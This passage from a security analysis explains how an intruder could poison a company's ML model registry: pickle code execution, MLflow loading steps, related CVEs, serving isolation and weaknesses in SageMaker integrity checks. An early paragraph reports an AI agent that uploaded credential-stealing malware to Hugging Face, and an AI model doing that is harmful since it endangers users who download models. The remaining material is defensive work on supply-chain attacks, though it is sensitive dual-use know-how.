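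According to the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later found no unauthorised software release and no database write from the machines it examined. The post adds that the absence of a malicious release does not prove that the intruder lacked write access. The incident shows that an intruder can get deep into a company that distributes models, but not that anyone has used such access to replace a model.

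SecurityWeek and CrowdSec reported similar attacks on MLflow servers that summer. The attackers sought credentials or control of the servers, and neither report mentions a changed model.

Attackers publish malicious models of their own. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports on five that security researchers at malspark found in November 2026, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two contained a hidden Windows program for controlling a computer remotely. The program lay dormant until 26 November, when an update to the model files made the models begin every reply with a command to start it. People who downloaded the same model name before and after that date therefore received different files, much as they would if someone overwrote a model in a company's registry. But the attackers owned these repositories, so they did not have to break into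 anything. The number of downloads doesn't show how many computers the program infected.

Another case from the same month involved stolen credentials, which could let an attacker into a company's registry. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an AI agent that uploaded models containing a credential-stealing program. The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog, which investigated the uploads, found no data from any real victim.

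## Why loading a model file can run code

If an intruder has replaced fraud-score's `model.pkl`, the intruder's code runs while a replica loads the file, before the replica scores any payments. This follows from the design of the pickle format.

### A pickle file is a list of instructions

A pickle file is a small program for rebuilding an object. According to a comment in Python's source code, the program runs on a "virtual pickle machine", a simple interpreter that comes with Python. The machine carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches a stop instruction. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile that instructions add items to and take items from.

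This machine can't repeat instructions, compare values or do arithmetic. However, some of its instructions import a Python function by name, and others call that function with arguments from the stack (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PICKLEBALL*, 2025).

Suppose the training job saved the date on which it trained version 12. In simplified form, the instructions would be:

1. Find `date` in Python's `datetime` module and put it on the stack.
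2. Put the numbers 2026, 3 and 14 on the stack.
3. Group the three numbers into one set of arguments.
4. Call `date` with those arguments and put the result on the stack.
5. Stop, and return the item on top of the stack.

The loading program now has an object for 14 March 2026. This is harmless because `date` only builds dates. But the name `date` came from the file, and by default the machine imports whatever function the file names. The documentation for Python's `pickle` module demonstrates the danger with a handwritten pickle that names a function for running operating system commands and uses it to print "hello world", where an intruder could substitute a harmful command.

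Pickle stores only a function's name, so the function must already be on the loading machine. This hardly limits an attacker, because every normal Python installation includes functions that run commands. Fraud-score is also a model built with scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, and MLflow's scikit-learn functions use cloudpickle by default, according to MLflow's documentation. Cloudpickle extends pickle and can store a function's code as well as its name.

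Pickle can call functions while loading a file because plain data cannot describe every object. Python's documentation describes an object that reads a text file line by line. Pickle can't save an open file, so the object saves the file's name and the current line number. On loading, a function reopens the file and reads forward to that line. Developers can also define a `__reduce__` method, which returns a function and its arguments. Pickle writes both into the file, and the program that loads the file calls the function with those arguments. A malicious pickle makes that program call a harmful function in the same way.

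### Why checks on the loaded model come too late

The function call in step 4 happens while the machine is still rebuilding the object. The program that requested the model receives nothing until the machine stops, so it can't check the model's type or test its predictions before then. If a later instruction fails, Python raises an error but doesn't undo the earlier calls.

In Python's "hello world" example, the loading program receives the number 0, the command function's return value. A replica that received 0 instead of a model would fail, and someone would probably investigate. But Hawkins noted that an attacker can add a command to a working model. The replica would then start normally.

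A reviewer who loads a pickled model to measure its accuracy before release also runs any code it contains on their own machine. Python's documentation recommends examining an untrusted pickle with `pickletools`, which lists the pickle's instructions without running them.

### How MLflow gets from a model name to the pickle file

The program that runs in each replica need not mention pickle at all. It can call MLflow's general function `load_model` with the model's name. MLflow's source code for version 2.1.1, an older release, shows what happens next:

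1. MLflow finds the files that belong to the requested name and downloads the whole model package.
2. It compares `requirements.txt` with the packages installed on the machine and warns about any differences.
3. It reads `MLmodel`, which lists the model's "flavors", the forms in which programs can load it. Loading stops here if the general Python form is missing.
4. If `MLmodel` mentions a folder of source code, MLflow adds that folder to the places where Python looks for modules.
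5. It imports the module that `MLmodel` names as the loader. For fraud-score, this is `mlflow.sklearn`.
6. It calls the module's loading function, which opens `model.pkl` and rebuilds the object.
7. It checks that the object has a method for making predictions, and returns it to the program.

Version 2.1.1 looked up models by version number or stage, an older kind of label, while newer versions also accept aliases. Code in an intruder's pickle file runs in step 6, so the check in step 7 is too late to stop it. The warning in step 2 covers only package versions, and no step compares the files with those the company approved.

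Steps 4 and 5 are also risky because the package determines which code MLflow imports. Importing a Python module runs the statements in it, so an intruder who can edit `MLmodel` and add source code to the package may not need a malicious pickle.

According to MLflow's documentation, newer versions of MLflow add one more file to each package they download from the registry. The file lists the model's registered name and version number, which can help an investigator establish which record a replica used, but it would still show version 12 if someone had overwritten version 12's files.

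### The MLflow advisories of 2024

On 4 June 2024, HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI, published ten CVE numbers for code that MLflow runs when someone loads a model or starts a project. Its *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024) rates each one 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

| What the user loads or runs | CVE number | First affected MLflow version |
|---|---|---|
| Scikit-learn model | CVE-2024-37052 and CVE-2024-37053 | 1.1.0 |
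| Custom Python model | CVE-2024-37054 | 0.9.0 |
| Model from pmdarima, a forecasting library | CVE-2024-37055 | 1.24.0 |
| LightGBM model saved in scikit-learn form | CVE-2024-37056 | 1.23.0 |
| Keras model with custom objects | CVE-2024-37057 | 2.0.0rc0 |
| LangChain agent | CVE-2024-37058 | 2.5.0 |
| PyTorch model | CVE-2024-37059 | 0.5.0 |
| MLflow recipe, a predefined workflow | CVE-2024-37060 | 1.27.0 |
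| MLflow project, a package of code to run | CVE-2024-37061 | 1.11.0 |

The first eight numbers refer to essentially the same attack. Someone uploads a model containing a malicious pickle, and MLflow runs the pickle on the machine of whoever loads the model. The last two concern workflows and projects, which users start in order to run code.

HiddenLayer first contacted MLflow's maintainers on 20 December 2023. It received an acknowledgement on 27 February 2024, after several reminders, and reported no fix when it published the flaws in June.

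Public databases differ on which versions are affected. The record for the first scikit-learn CVE, as GCVE (2024) reproduces it, covers version 1.1.0 and all later versions. For the pmdarima CVE, GitLab lists versions up to 2.13.1 and says no solution is available. OSV's entry for the scikit-learn problem, *PYSEC-2026-1636* (2026), lists 2.14.1 as the last affected version. The record GCVE reproduces also includes an assessment by CISA, which knew of no exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total.

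The last two version numbers probably reflect the newest release when someone wrote the original entry. They are weak evidence that later versions stopped running pickles, because MLflow's documentation still describes pickle-free formats as the default in an upcoming release. A vulnerability scanner that relies on such a list may not flag a newer MLflow server, even though the server's clients still load pickles.

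### Flaw or documented property?

Security researchers disagree about whether unsafe loading should get a CVE number. JFrog distinguishes implementation flaws, which developers should patch, from inherent risks of a format. Its example is an imaginary library function with "unpickle" in its name that loads any pickle it receives. According to JFrog, most people would not consider this function a vulnerability, because Python's documentation warns about pickle, the function's name makes the danger clear, and a fix would usually break the function.

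The manual for Python 2.2, released in 2001, already explained in its section *3.14.6 Security* how a program could restrict the classes that a pickle file builds.

JFrog's reasons apply less well to MLflow. The name `load_model` does not include the word "pickle", and a user may not know which format a package contains. A fix seems possible for many models, since MLflow supports other formats and plans to make them the default. In a shared registry, anyone who can upload a model may be able to run code on a colleague's machine, which the people who set the registry's permissions probably did not intend.

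HiddenLayer still reports such cases as vulnerabilities. Its *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) lists CVE-2026-3071, published in February 2026, for unsafe loading in Flair, a language-processing library. Fixing this kind of flaw can be difficult. Kellas and colleagues found that Flair's developers had turned off a restricted loader in PyTorch, the machine learning framework Flair uses, because the loader rejected Flair's own models.

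The owners of fraud-score would be safer treating the problem as a property of the pickle format. Upgrading MLflow will not make `model.pkl` harmless if the new version still loads pickles. The CVEs are mainly useful as a list of loading functions that need protection. JFrog considers inherent risks more frightening than ordinary flaws because no patch or CVE number alerts users to them.

Python's advice to unpickle only trusted data doesn't solve the problem either. The replicas are set up to trust fraud-score because it comes from the company's own registry, and the attack exploits that trust. The same documentation has a warning more relevant to a registry, against loading data that someone could have tampered with, and it suggests using an HMAC to detect tampering.

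### Which formats can run code

The risk varies by format. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorts 15 model formats by whether an attacker could insert code into them. The following table draws mainly on that classification and on the comparison by Kellas and colleagues. It adds skops, a library for saving scikit-learn models without pickle.

| Format | Can loading or running the model run an attacker's code? | Reason |
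|---|---|---|
| Pickle, cloudpickle, joblib, dill | Yes, by design | The file names functions for the loading program to call |
| Keras HDF5 | Yes, if the model contains a custom code layer | The file can store compiled Python code |
| TorchScript | Possibly | The format allows executable metadata or function calls during loading |
| TensorFlow SavedModel, Checkpoint and TFLite | Possibly, under certain conditions | Models can use custom operations, which the program must load separately |
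| skops | Only through types that the program trusts | The loader checks each type before building the object |
| ONNX, GGUF | No known way to insert code in 2024 | The file contains weights and predefined operations |
| Safetensors, JSON, MessagePack | No | The file contains only numbers and other simple data |
| NumPy's NPY and NPZ | Not by default | The file normally contains arrays of numbers, and NumPy refuses pickled objects unless the program allows them |

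The answers also depend on the loader's version and settings, because some newer loaders refuse code that older ones would run.

The two studies disagree slightly about ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. Zhao and colleagues classify it as secure. Kellas and colleagues say attackers could abuse some operations in both ONNX and SavedModel in specific settings, but the researchers knew of no real attack that did so. Almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face used pickle, so replacing pickle would remove the format attackers use most.

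Many organisations would have a lot of pickle models to replace. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained a pickle model, and 21% offered their models only as pickles. The share in private registries could be higher or lower than on this public site, but a company that uses MLflow's defaults for scikit-learn will have pickles in its registry.

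### Other files in the package that can run code

Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers put their own Python function into a model as a "Lambda layer". Model files in the older HDF5 format store that function as compiled code. JFrog demonstrated that loading a model can run code even without pickle, by altering a Keras file so that it opened the Calculator program when loaded.

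MLflow can add a pickle to a Keras package even when the main model file contains none. Developers sometimes need to save extra functions with a model, and MLflow stores these "custom objects" in a separate file using cloudpickle. In the code that HiddenLayer examined, the loader unpickled this file if it was present. An intruder might therefore add such a file without changing the existing ones. A check that compares only the digests of known files would miss the addition.

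Some packages contain ordinary Python code. A developer can write a custom model class that prepares the data, runs the model and adjusts its answers. MLflow normally saves an object of this class with cloudpickle. Since version 2.12.2, its "models from code" option can instead store certain models as a Python script. MLflow recommends this option partly because it avoids pickle. Reviewers can also read a script much more easily than a pickle. But the script still runs when MLflow loads the model, so an intruder who can edit it can run code.

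The source code folder in step 4 carries the same risk. A company may keep a small helper module there that converts currencies before the model scores a payment. Every replica that imports this module runs its code with the same rights as the rest of the serving program. Changing the module would not alter `model.pkl` or the registry record.

Hugging Face's libraries have an option called `trust_remote_code` that lets them run Python files from a model's repository when loading the model. An intruder who can turn this option on and choose the model may not need write access to any of the company's model files. HiddenLayer's *Cloudpickle Load on PyFunc Model Load Leading to Code Execution* (2024) lists a related flaw from June 2026 in ChromaDB, a database for AI applications. A user with permission to update a collection of data could change its settings to load a malicious Hugging Face model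 with the option turned on, and ChromaDB would then run the attacker's code.

Dependency lists usually take effect before loading, because MLflow installs packages through its deployment tools rather than through `load_model`. Some Python packages run a set-up script during installation, and all run code when a program imports them. If an intruder adds a malicious package to `requirements.txt`, its code may therefore run before any replica opens `model.pkl`.

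A flaw in MLflow 3.8.0 let an attacker run commands through a dependency list without creating a malicious package. NVD's *CVE-2025-15379 Detail* explains that, with one deployment setting, MLflow copied entries from the model package's `python_env.yaml` file directly into a system command. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15379* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 and names 3.8.2 as the fixed version. JFrog would call this an implementation flaw, and upgrading removes it.

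### Why data-only weights do not make a package safe

Suppose the company rebuilds fraud-score with XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, and saves the new model as JSON. An intruder can no longer use the model file to name a function for Python to call. The rest of the package still needs protection:

| File in the package | How a change could run code | When |
|---|---|---|
| JSON model file | Only through a flaw in the program that reads it | Loading |
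| `MLmodel` | By naming a different loader module | Loading |
| Source code folder | By changing a module that the model uses | Loading or prediction |
| Dependency lists | By adding a malicious package | Deployment or a later import |

If the company checks only the JSON file's digest, a poisoned package can pass, because the intruder has no reason to change that file. The check has to cover every file and reject any file that the approved package did not contain.

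Another risk is that developers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats received 1.7 billion downloads a month. The safety of a package with both depends on which file the loader opens, and an older program may still open the pickle. The company could avoid this by registering the converted model as a new version without the pickle file, and then moving "production" to it.

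Even a file that contains only data can cause harm if the program reading it has a bug. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* says that the library does not fully check JSON model files, and that a manipulated file might crash the program. XGBoost's developers don't expect this to be a security problem for most users, but they recommend testing a model in an isolated environment before loading it in a critical one. A crash could take fraud-score out of service, and an attacker can sometimes turn a memory error into code execution. That requires an exploitable bug, whereas a malicious pickle only uses a documented feature.

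## When the altered model is loaded and what its code can reach

The intruder's code runs only when a process loads the altered model file, and it can then do whatever that process has permission to do. The damage therefore depends on which programs load fraud-score, when they load it and what permissions they have.

### What makes a program load the file

A replica of fraud-score loads the model when it starts, then answers every request from the copy in memory. KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes (software that runs containers across many machines), works similarly. Its documentation describes a helper container that downloads the model before the model server starts. pkg.go.dev's *Model Registry Custom Storage Initializer* describes a variant that first looks up the files' address in a model registry. With this variant, a change to either the registry record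 or the files takes effect the next time a replica starts.

A replica may start because someone deploys a new release, Kubernetes replaces a crashed machine, or growing traffic requires another replica. KServe can also shut down every copy of an idle model and start one again when requests return, according to CNCF (2025), which hosts the project. A rarely used model may therefore load several times a day, while a busy one runs for weeks without reloading.

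The nightly rescoring job also loads the model, as does a retraining job that compares version 12 with its possible successor. An analyst may open the model in a notebook to find out why it blocked a customer's payment. The intruder's code may therefore run first on a machine outside production.

Caches can delay the attack or prolong it. On AWS's HyperPod service, each new replica downloads the model from remote storage unless the customer has set up a local cache. KServe has an optional cache, off by default, that lets several replicas on one machine share a downloaded copy. It finds that copy by the model's address, which stays the same when someone overwrites the file. A new replica might therefore load a clean copy cached earlier and never receive the intruder's file. But if the cache holds the altered file, replicas may keep loading it after the company has repaired the original.

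Loading doesn't always require a restart. Seldon's *Multi-Model Serving* explains that Seldon Core 2, another serving platform for Kubernetes, moves the least recently used models from memory to local disk when memory runs short, then reloads a model when a request for it arrives. If an intruder had altered the copy on disk, an ordinary scoring request could run the code planted in it.

### One morning with four replicas

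Suppose the intruder overwrites `model.pkl` at 02:00 and routine maintenance restarts two of the four replicas at 06:00. The company uses no cache and doesn't check the file before loading it.

| Time | Event | Replicas 1 and 2 | Replicas 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The intruder overwrites version 12's file | Clean model in memory | Clean model in memory |
| 06:00 | Maintenance restarts replicas 1 and 2 | Intruder's code runs | Clean model in memory |
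| 09:30 | An analyst loads version 12 in a notebook | Intruder's code may still be running | Clean model in memory |

For the first four hours, the attack has no effect on production. If the company restored the original file at 05:00, no replica would load the altered one. By 07:00, replicas 1 and 2 would have loaded it, and anything the intruder's code had started on them could keep running even after the company restored the file.

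At 10:00, an operator would probably see four healthy replicas, all reporting version 12. The version number comes from the registry record, which the intruder did not change. If the altered model still detects fraud as well as before, the scores look normal too. An operator who noticed something odd might rule out the model because nobody has released a new version since last week.

A registry does not display the differences between the replicas. Replicas 1 and 2 started after the upload, their copies of `model.pkl` have a different digest, and they may be connecting to an unfamiliar address. The company could have a separate process record the digest before the loader opens the file and send it to a central log, where the operator would see two digests for version 12. Recording the digest after loading is less reliable because the intruder's code could falsify the entry.

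Restarting all four replicas, a common response to odd behaviour, would cause replicas 3 and 4 to load the altered file too. The operator should instead take replicas 1 and 2 out of service, preserve them for the investigation and leave the other two running.

### The code gets the rights of the process that loads it

The damage an altered file can do depends heavily on where it loads. For fraud-score, the three most likely places might compare as follows.

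| Where version 12 loads | Credentials within reach | Data within reach | Network reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving replica | The service's cloud role and any secrets in its environment variables | Live payments and their scores | Systems that the service can contact, and the internet unless the company blocks it |
| Retraining job | A role that can read training data and write new models | Past payments, perhaps several years of them | Storage, and often code repositories and package sites |
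| Analyst's workstation | The analyst's own logins, probably including the registry | Files, notebooks and email that the analyst can open | The office network and the internet |

The serving replica handles the most sensitive live data, but the company can restrict it tightly because it performs only one task. A retraining job is more useful to an intruder who wants to poison other models, because it has to write model files. The workstation is the hardest to restrict because analysts need access to many systems.

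On SageMaker, the code runs with the permissions of the execution role assigned to the job or deployed model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3059* (2026), an advisory about Amazon's SageMaker library for Python, confirms that an attacker who runs code in a serving container gets this role's permissions.

Those permissions can be wide. According to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, a role that a customer creates through the web console automatically receives a policy called AmazonSageMakerFullAccess, whose permissions AWS describes as "fairly broad". The policy allows reading, writing and deleting S3 files only if the bucket or file name contains certain words, such as "sagemaker". But the example training job in the same documentation saves its output under a path that begins with "sagemaker". A serving container with this role could overwrite any model stored that way, even though it only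 needs to read one.

AWS also provides narrower sample policies. The one for deployed models allows reading S3 files but not writing them, and the one for training jobs allows both. As written, each applies to every bucket, but AWS shows how to limit it to named buckets and files. If the fraud-score company used the sample for deployed models without limiting it, the intruder's code could not alter other models in S3 but might be able to copy them and the training data.

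On Azure ML, a deployed model answers requests at an endpoint. Hawkins lists what an attacker who controls the endpoint could do: intercept the data going in and out, copy or replace the model, use the machine for other computing, or overload it. The attacker might also find credentials in environment variables that open other Azure resources. Hawkins's demonstration ends when he gets a command line on the endpoint, so it doesn't include these later steps. What else an attacker can reach depends largely on which credentials the company has put in the container.

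### KServe and Seldon Core

In 2024, JFrog examined how far malicious code could get from a serving container on KServe and Seldon Core. On both platforms, its researchers could easily run code in the container by uploading a malicious model.

KServe ran each model in its own pod, Kubernetes's unit for one or more containers that run together, and code in one pod could not reach a model in another. With code execution alone, JFrog also could not reach datasets or move further into the network.

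On Seldon Core, all the models ran in the same container, so code in one model could copy the others or alter them to return false answers. According to JFrog, uploading a new model almost always requires fewer rights than editing an existing one. On a shared server, someone with permission to deploy a minor test model might therefore gain control of the fraud-score model.

Seldon has kept the shared design. Seldon Core 2 serves several models from one server by default, according to Seldon's *Models*, and Seldon's *Scheduling* describes loading several models in a single pod. A company can still separate an important model by tagging a server and having the model require that tag. Adding a "fraud" tag to an ordinary server would bring fraud-score there but would not keep other models away, because the server would still have its standard tags. The company would need a server with only the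 "fraud" tag, and would have to control who can deploy models that request that tag.

KServe's standard design still separates models. With this design, Red Hat's KServe-based platform gives each model a dedicated server. But CNCF's 2025 description of KServe also includes ModelMesh, a component for companies with many models that change often. Red Hat's *Installing the multi-model serving platform* explains that models on its ModelMesh platform share a server. JFrog's favourable finding therefore shouldn't be applied to a KServe installation that uses ModelMesh. Red Hat deprecated its ModelMesh platform in OpenShift AI 2.19 and recommends moving to dedicated servers.

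Even separate pods usually share the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. JFrog warns that code can escape from a container by exploiting a kernel flaw that gives a local user higher privileges. An intruder could include such an exploit in the altered model. Prompt kernel updates reduce this risk, and running the most sensitive models on their own machines limits what an escape would expose.

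### Can infected models spread through a registry?

In JFrog's scenario, an attack that starts with a malicious public model infects a whole company. After taking control of the registry, the attacker adds malicious code to every model there. Servers and employees request the latest versions during normal work, run the code and spread it further, as with a computer worm. The scenario is hypothetical and depends on several conditions.

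The attacker first needs credentials with write access to many models. A data scientist at a small company may well have them. At a company where each team can write only to its own models, the infection would at first reach only that team's models.

The model packages must also be able to carry code, which is easiest with pickles.

JFrog assumes that programs request the latest version of a model. The fraud-score replicas request the version with the alias "production", so the attacker would have to overwrite version 12's files or move the alias to reach them.

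Enough programs must then load the infected models before anyone notices. If the company logs uploads to storage, the hundreds of uploads needed to overwrite several hundred models are easier to spot than the single upload in the fraud-score example.

The infection can spread further only if a newly infected machine has write access that the attacker lacked. If the first stolen account can change every model in the company, the attacker doesn't need a worm. Spreading matters more where teams have separate permissions. For example, an analyst on the fraud team might load an infected model from the credit team, and the code could then use the analyst's login to alter the fraud-score model.

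A serving replica with read-only access cannot spread the infection back to the registry, but a retraining job has to write model files, so it can do so unless its output goes to a separate bucket and must pass a check before registration. JFrog's scenario is therefore most plausible at a company where many people can write to a shared registry and load each other's pickles.

### Isolation as a control

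Isolation can leave the intruder's code with little to reach, though it does not stop the code from running. The easiest measure for fraud-score is to let the replicas' cloud role read only version 12's files. On SageMaker, AWS recommends limiting the role to the model file and container image that the deployment uses. AWS's *Permissions* describes a second barrier, a rule on the private network that limits which S3 buckets anything inside it can reach. This rule still helps if someone later gives the role too many rights.

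The replicas' read-only access should cover any shared cache as well as the registry and the artifact store. NVIDIA's *Helm Model Caching* describes a setup in which serving programs can read a shared cache but not change it. If no shared storage is available, each pod downloads its own copy of the model to a folder that other pods do not use. In both cases, code in one replica cannot use the cache to infect another.

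Blocking outbound traffic would have interfered with the attack Hawkins demonstrated, in which the deployed machine connects to the attacker, who sends commands over that connection. SageMaker allows such connections by default. AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* describes a setting called network isolation, which stops a container from making any outbound network call, even to S3. The setting also withholds AWS credentials from the container. SageMaker still uses the execution role to fetch the model, but does so outside the container, so code in the model cannot use the role.

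This setting is simpler than restricting traffic through a private network, which AWS warns that customers can misconfigure, but it does not suit every model. If fraud-score had to look up a cardholder's recent payments in a database before scoring a new one, it could not run under full network isolation. The calling program could instead look up those payments and include them in the request. The company could also use a private network that allows connections only to that database, but the intruder's code could then contact the database too.

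Giving every model its own container costs more. Seldon's *What is Multi-Model Serving and How Does it Transform your ML Infrastructure?* calculates that 20,000 models in separate pods would need about 200 machines, because Kubernetes limits each machine to 110 pods. Seldon expects shared servers to need roughly a tenth of the memory. Seldon sells multi-model serving software, but the pod limit is a real constraint at that scale. The limit matters much less to a company with a few dozen models, and a larger company could reserve separate containers for models that handle sensitive data or important decisions.

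### The requests and answers remain exposed

Even a fully isolated replica has to receive payments and return scores, so the intruder's code can read every payment the replica handles and change every score. It could, for example, mark all payments to one merchant as safe. The intruder could also trigger the code from outside by making a card payment for a preset, unusual amount. None of this requires an outbound connection or a cloud credential.

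Getting stolen data out is harder but may still be possible. An intruder who controls a program that calls fraud-score could receive the data hidden in the scores. The intruder's code might also write payment details to the log, where anyone with access could read them. According to AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, SageMaker's internal processes still handle logs and metrics when network isolation is on.

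The company can reduce this exposure by sending fraud-score only the fields it needs and replacing card numbers with substitute codes. The calling program can reject any answer that is not a single score in the expected range, which leaves less room for hidden data. A false score within that range would still pass, so the company could also apply separate rules to large payments.

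## Integrity checks built into machine learning platforms

Isolation limits what the intruder's code can do after it starts. An integrity check is supposed to stop the altered file before the replica loads it. The replica computes a value from the file it downloaded and compares it with the value the company recorded when it approved the model. If the two differ, the replica refuses to load the file.

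An integrity check only works if someone who can replace the file can't also replace or forge the value used to check it. In 2026, Amazon disclosed four flaws in the SageMaker Python SDK, its open-source library for training and deploying models. Three of them let unauthorized people forge that value. In the fourth, one part of the library made no check.

### Comparing digests, HMACs and signatures

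The approved file is `m`, the intruder's replacement is `m*`, and the file a replica downloads is `x`. `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, which anyone can run.

The company stores the approved model's digest, `d = H(m)`, and the replica loads a file `x` only if `H(x) = d`. Nobody can feasibly build a malicious file with the same SHA-256 digest as the approved one, so the intruder has to overwrite `d` with the malicious file's digest, `H(m*)`, to pass the check.

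Whether that is possible depends on where the company keeps the digest `d`. In Hawkins's SageMaker demonstration, a digest stored next to the model in S3 would not have stopped the attacker, but one stored in a SageMaker record would have, because the attacker could not edit that record, provided that the serving container compared the digest with the file.

With an HMAC, the company stores `t = HMAC(k, m)`, where `k` is a secret key, and the replica checks that `HMAC(k, x) = t`. The company can store `t` beside the file, because an intruder without `k` can't compute `HMAC(k, m*)`. But every machine that loads the model needs `k`, so the company has to keep the key secret while delivering it to those machines.

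With a digital signature, the company stores `s = Sign(private key, m)`, and the replica runs `Verify(public key, x, s)`. An intruder gains nothing by reading the public key but can defeat the check by replacing it. To do this, the intruder creates a new pair of keys, signs `m*` with the new private key, and puts the new public key where the replica looks for the old one.

| Check | What an intruder who can replace the file also needs |
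|---|---|
| Digest beside the file | Nothing else |
| Digest in a separate place | Write access to that place |
| HMAC | Read access to the secret key |
| Digital signature | The private key, or write access to the place where the replica finds the public key |

A protected digest and a signature both rely on something that the intruder may read but must not change. Each new model version has a new digest, so someone has to update the protected copy at each release, while one public key can verify all versions for years. But every version the company has ever signed still passes the check. If the intruder moves the "production" alias back to a signed but faulty version 7, the signature is valid.

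Whichever design the company chooses, the check has to cover the whole package, and the replica has to load the same copy it checked.

### How SageMaker's library exposed its HMAC key

ModelBuilder, a component of the SageMaker Python SDK, prepares a model's files for deployment and creates the model on SageMaker. It used an HMAC to protect those files, so the serving container needed the secret key, which ModelBuilder supplied in the environment variable `SAGEMAKER_SERVE_SECRET_KEY`.

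SageMaker stores such variables with the model's settings, which users can look up. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026), a bulletin of 14 May, explains that the lookup functions DescribeModel, DescribeEndpointConfig and DescribeModelPackage returned the key in plain text. DescribeModelPackage reads a version's record in SageMaker's model registry, so for some models the registry itself exposed the key that protected their files.

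An intruder who could call one of these functions and write to the model's S3 location could read the key, compute a valid HMAC for an altered file, and upload the file and its HMAC. The container would then accept the file. This flaw is CVE-2026-8596. According to OSV, it affected models that ModelBuilder prepared for TorchServe, Multi-Model Server, TensorFlow Serving, SageMaker Distribution or Triton.

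Hawkins's attacker had much the same access, so the HMAC added only one lookup to such an attack. It would still have stopped an attacker who could write to the bucket but had no rights in SageMaker, such as one using a stolen identity that only uploads training output.

CVE-2026-8597 is simpler. Triton, a program that runs models and answers requests, loads the customer's model with a handler script supplied by ModelBuilder. The handler rebuilt objects from a pickle without checking the file first, so an attacker with write access to the model's S3 location could run code without a key. Fluid Attacks' *Missing subresource integrity check In sagemaker*, a copy of the advisory text in a security company's database, says the malicious code would run automatically at the container's next "lifecycle event". A restart is one example.

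The severity scores could mislead a company that fixes the highest-scoring flaws first. OSV's *CVE-2026-8596* (2026) rates the exposed key 8.5 out of 10, while OSV's *CVE-2026-8597* (2026) rates the missing check 6.4. Yet the missing check was easier to exploit, and both flaws led to code running in the serving container. The ratings differ only because exposing the key counts as a serious loss of confidential information in itself.

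Upgrading the library does not repair existing models. AWS warns that a model built with an affected version may keep the key in its settings until someone rebuilds it. Triton models also need rebuilding, probably because ModelBuilder copies a script into each model package when it prepares the model, and upgrading the library doesn't change those copies.

Companies that can't upgrade immediately can recreate each model without the environment variable and limit who can write to the model files. Fluid Attacks also lists monitoring those files for unexpected changes as a mitigation. Limiting write access matters more than removing the variable, which only hides the key from future lookups, because an intruder may already have copied the key.

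### A plain digest replaced the HMAC

AWS's bulletin names the fixed versions but does not describe the new check. The library's published code does. In AWS's *Source code for sagemaker.serve.validations.check_integrity*, the check works as follows:

1. It computes the SHA-256 digest of the pickle's contents.
2. It looks for a file called `metadata.json` and raises an error if the file is missing.
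3. It reads the expected digest from that file and raises an error if the two digests differ.

The integrity check no longer uses a secret key, so there is no key to leak. But ModelBuilder keeps the expected digest in the model package. For Triton, AWS's *Source code for sagemaker.serve.model_builder_utils* shows that it writes the digest to `metadata.json`, in the same folder as the pickle, `serve.pkl`. AWS's *Source code for sagemaker.serve.model_server.multi_model_server.prepare* shows the same arrangement for Multi-Model Server.

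This design stores the digest beside the file, which is the weakest option in the table above. The check detects a damaged upload and would catch an intruder who replaced `serve.pkl` without updating `metadata.json`. It does not stop an intruder who can write to the folder and knows how the check works.

In one respect the new check is weaker than the HMAC it replaced, because an attacker can forge the digest with only write access to S3, whereas forging the HMAC also required read access to the model's settings. The change still makes sense if many people in a company could read the settings, because the HMAC then offered little protection and could give false confidence. For Triton, which had no check before, even a plain digest is an improvement. But companies can't rely on the fixed version to prevent registry poisoning. That protection has to come from storage permissions, which AWS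 recommends tightening only as a temporary measure for companies that can't upgrade yet.

The check also covers only part of the package, because the code computes a digest of `serve.pkl` alone. On the Triton route, this pickle holds the customer's own instructions for loading the model and handling requests. The digest doesn't cover any separate weights file that those instructions open, the dependency list, or the script that ModelBuilder copies into the package. That script appears to run the check, so an intruder who can edit it may be able to remove the check.

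ModelBuilder has another Triton route that avoids pickle. When a customer supplies a PyTorch or TensorFlow model directly, ModelBuilder converts it to ONNX and skips the check. A comment in the code reads "nothing to sign". Skipping the check is reasonable where the concern is code execution through pickle, but it leaves the weights unprotected, so an intruder could replace the ONNX file with a model that gives false answers.

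AWS could have used a plain digest more safely by storing it in the model's settings, where it used to store the key. Disclosing the digest does no harm, and an intruder who can only write to S3 can't change it there. The program that compares the digests would have to come from the container image, because the intruder could edit a script in the package.

### Signed functions in training jobs and pipelines

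The other two flaws concern functions rather than registered models. The SageMaker library lets a data scientist mark a Python function with `@remote` to run it on an Amazon machine, or with `@step` to make it part of a pipeline. The library saves the function with cloudpickle and uploads it to S3, and the remote machine loads it from there. An intruder who replaces the saved function can run code in the training job or pipeline, rather than in a serving container.

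The library protected these functions with an HMAC too, and exposed the key in much the same way. In CVE-2026-1777, published in February 2026, the key was in the training job's environment variables, and the DescribeTrainingJob function returned it.

Public records differ on which component this flaw affected. OSV's *CVE-2026-1777* (2026) calls the exposed secret the "ModelBuilder HMAC signing key". OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1888* (2026), a longer advisory that includes AWS's security contact, describes saved functions and their results and does not mention ModelBuilder. The longer advisory is more likely to be right, because DescribeTrainingJob returns information about training jobs, not deployed models, and AWS disclosed the exposure of ModelBuilder's key separately in May, with different fixed versions.

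The longer record also contains a mistake. Its "workarounds" paragraph is about certificates for downloading models and seems to belong to another advisory, so following it would not protect the key.

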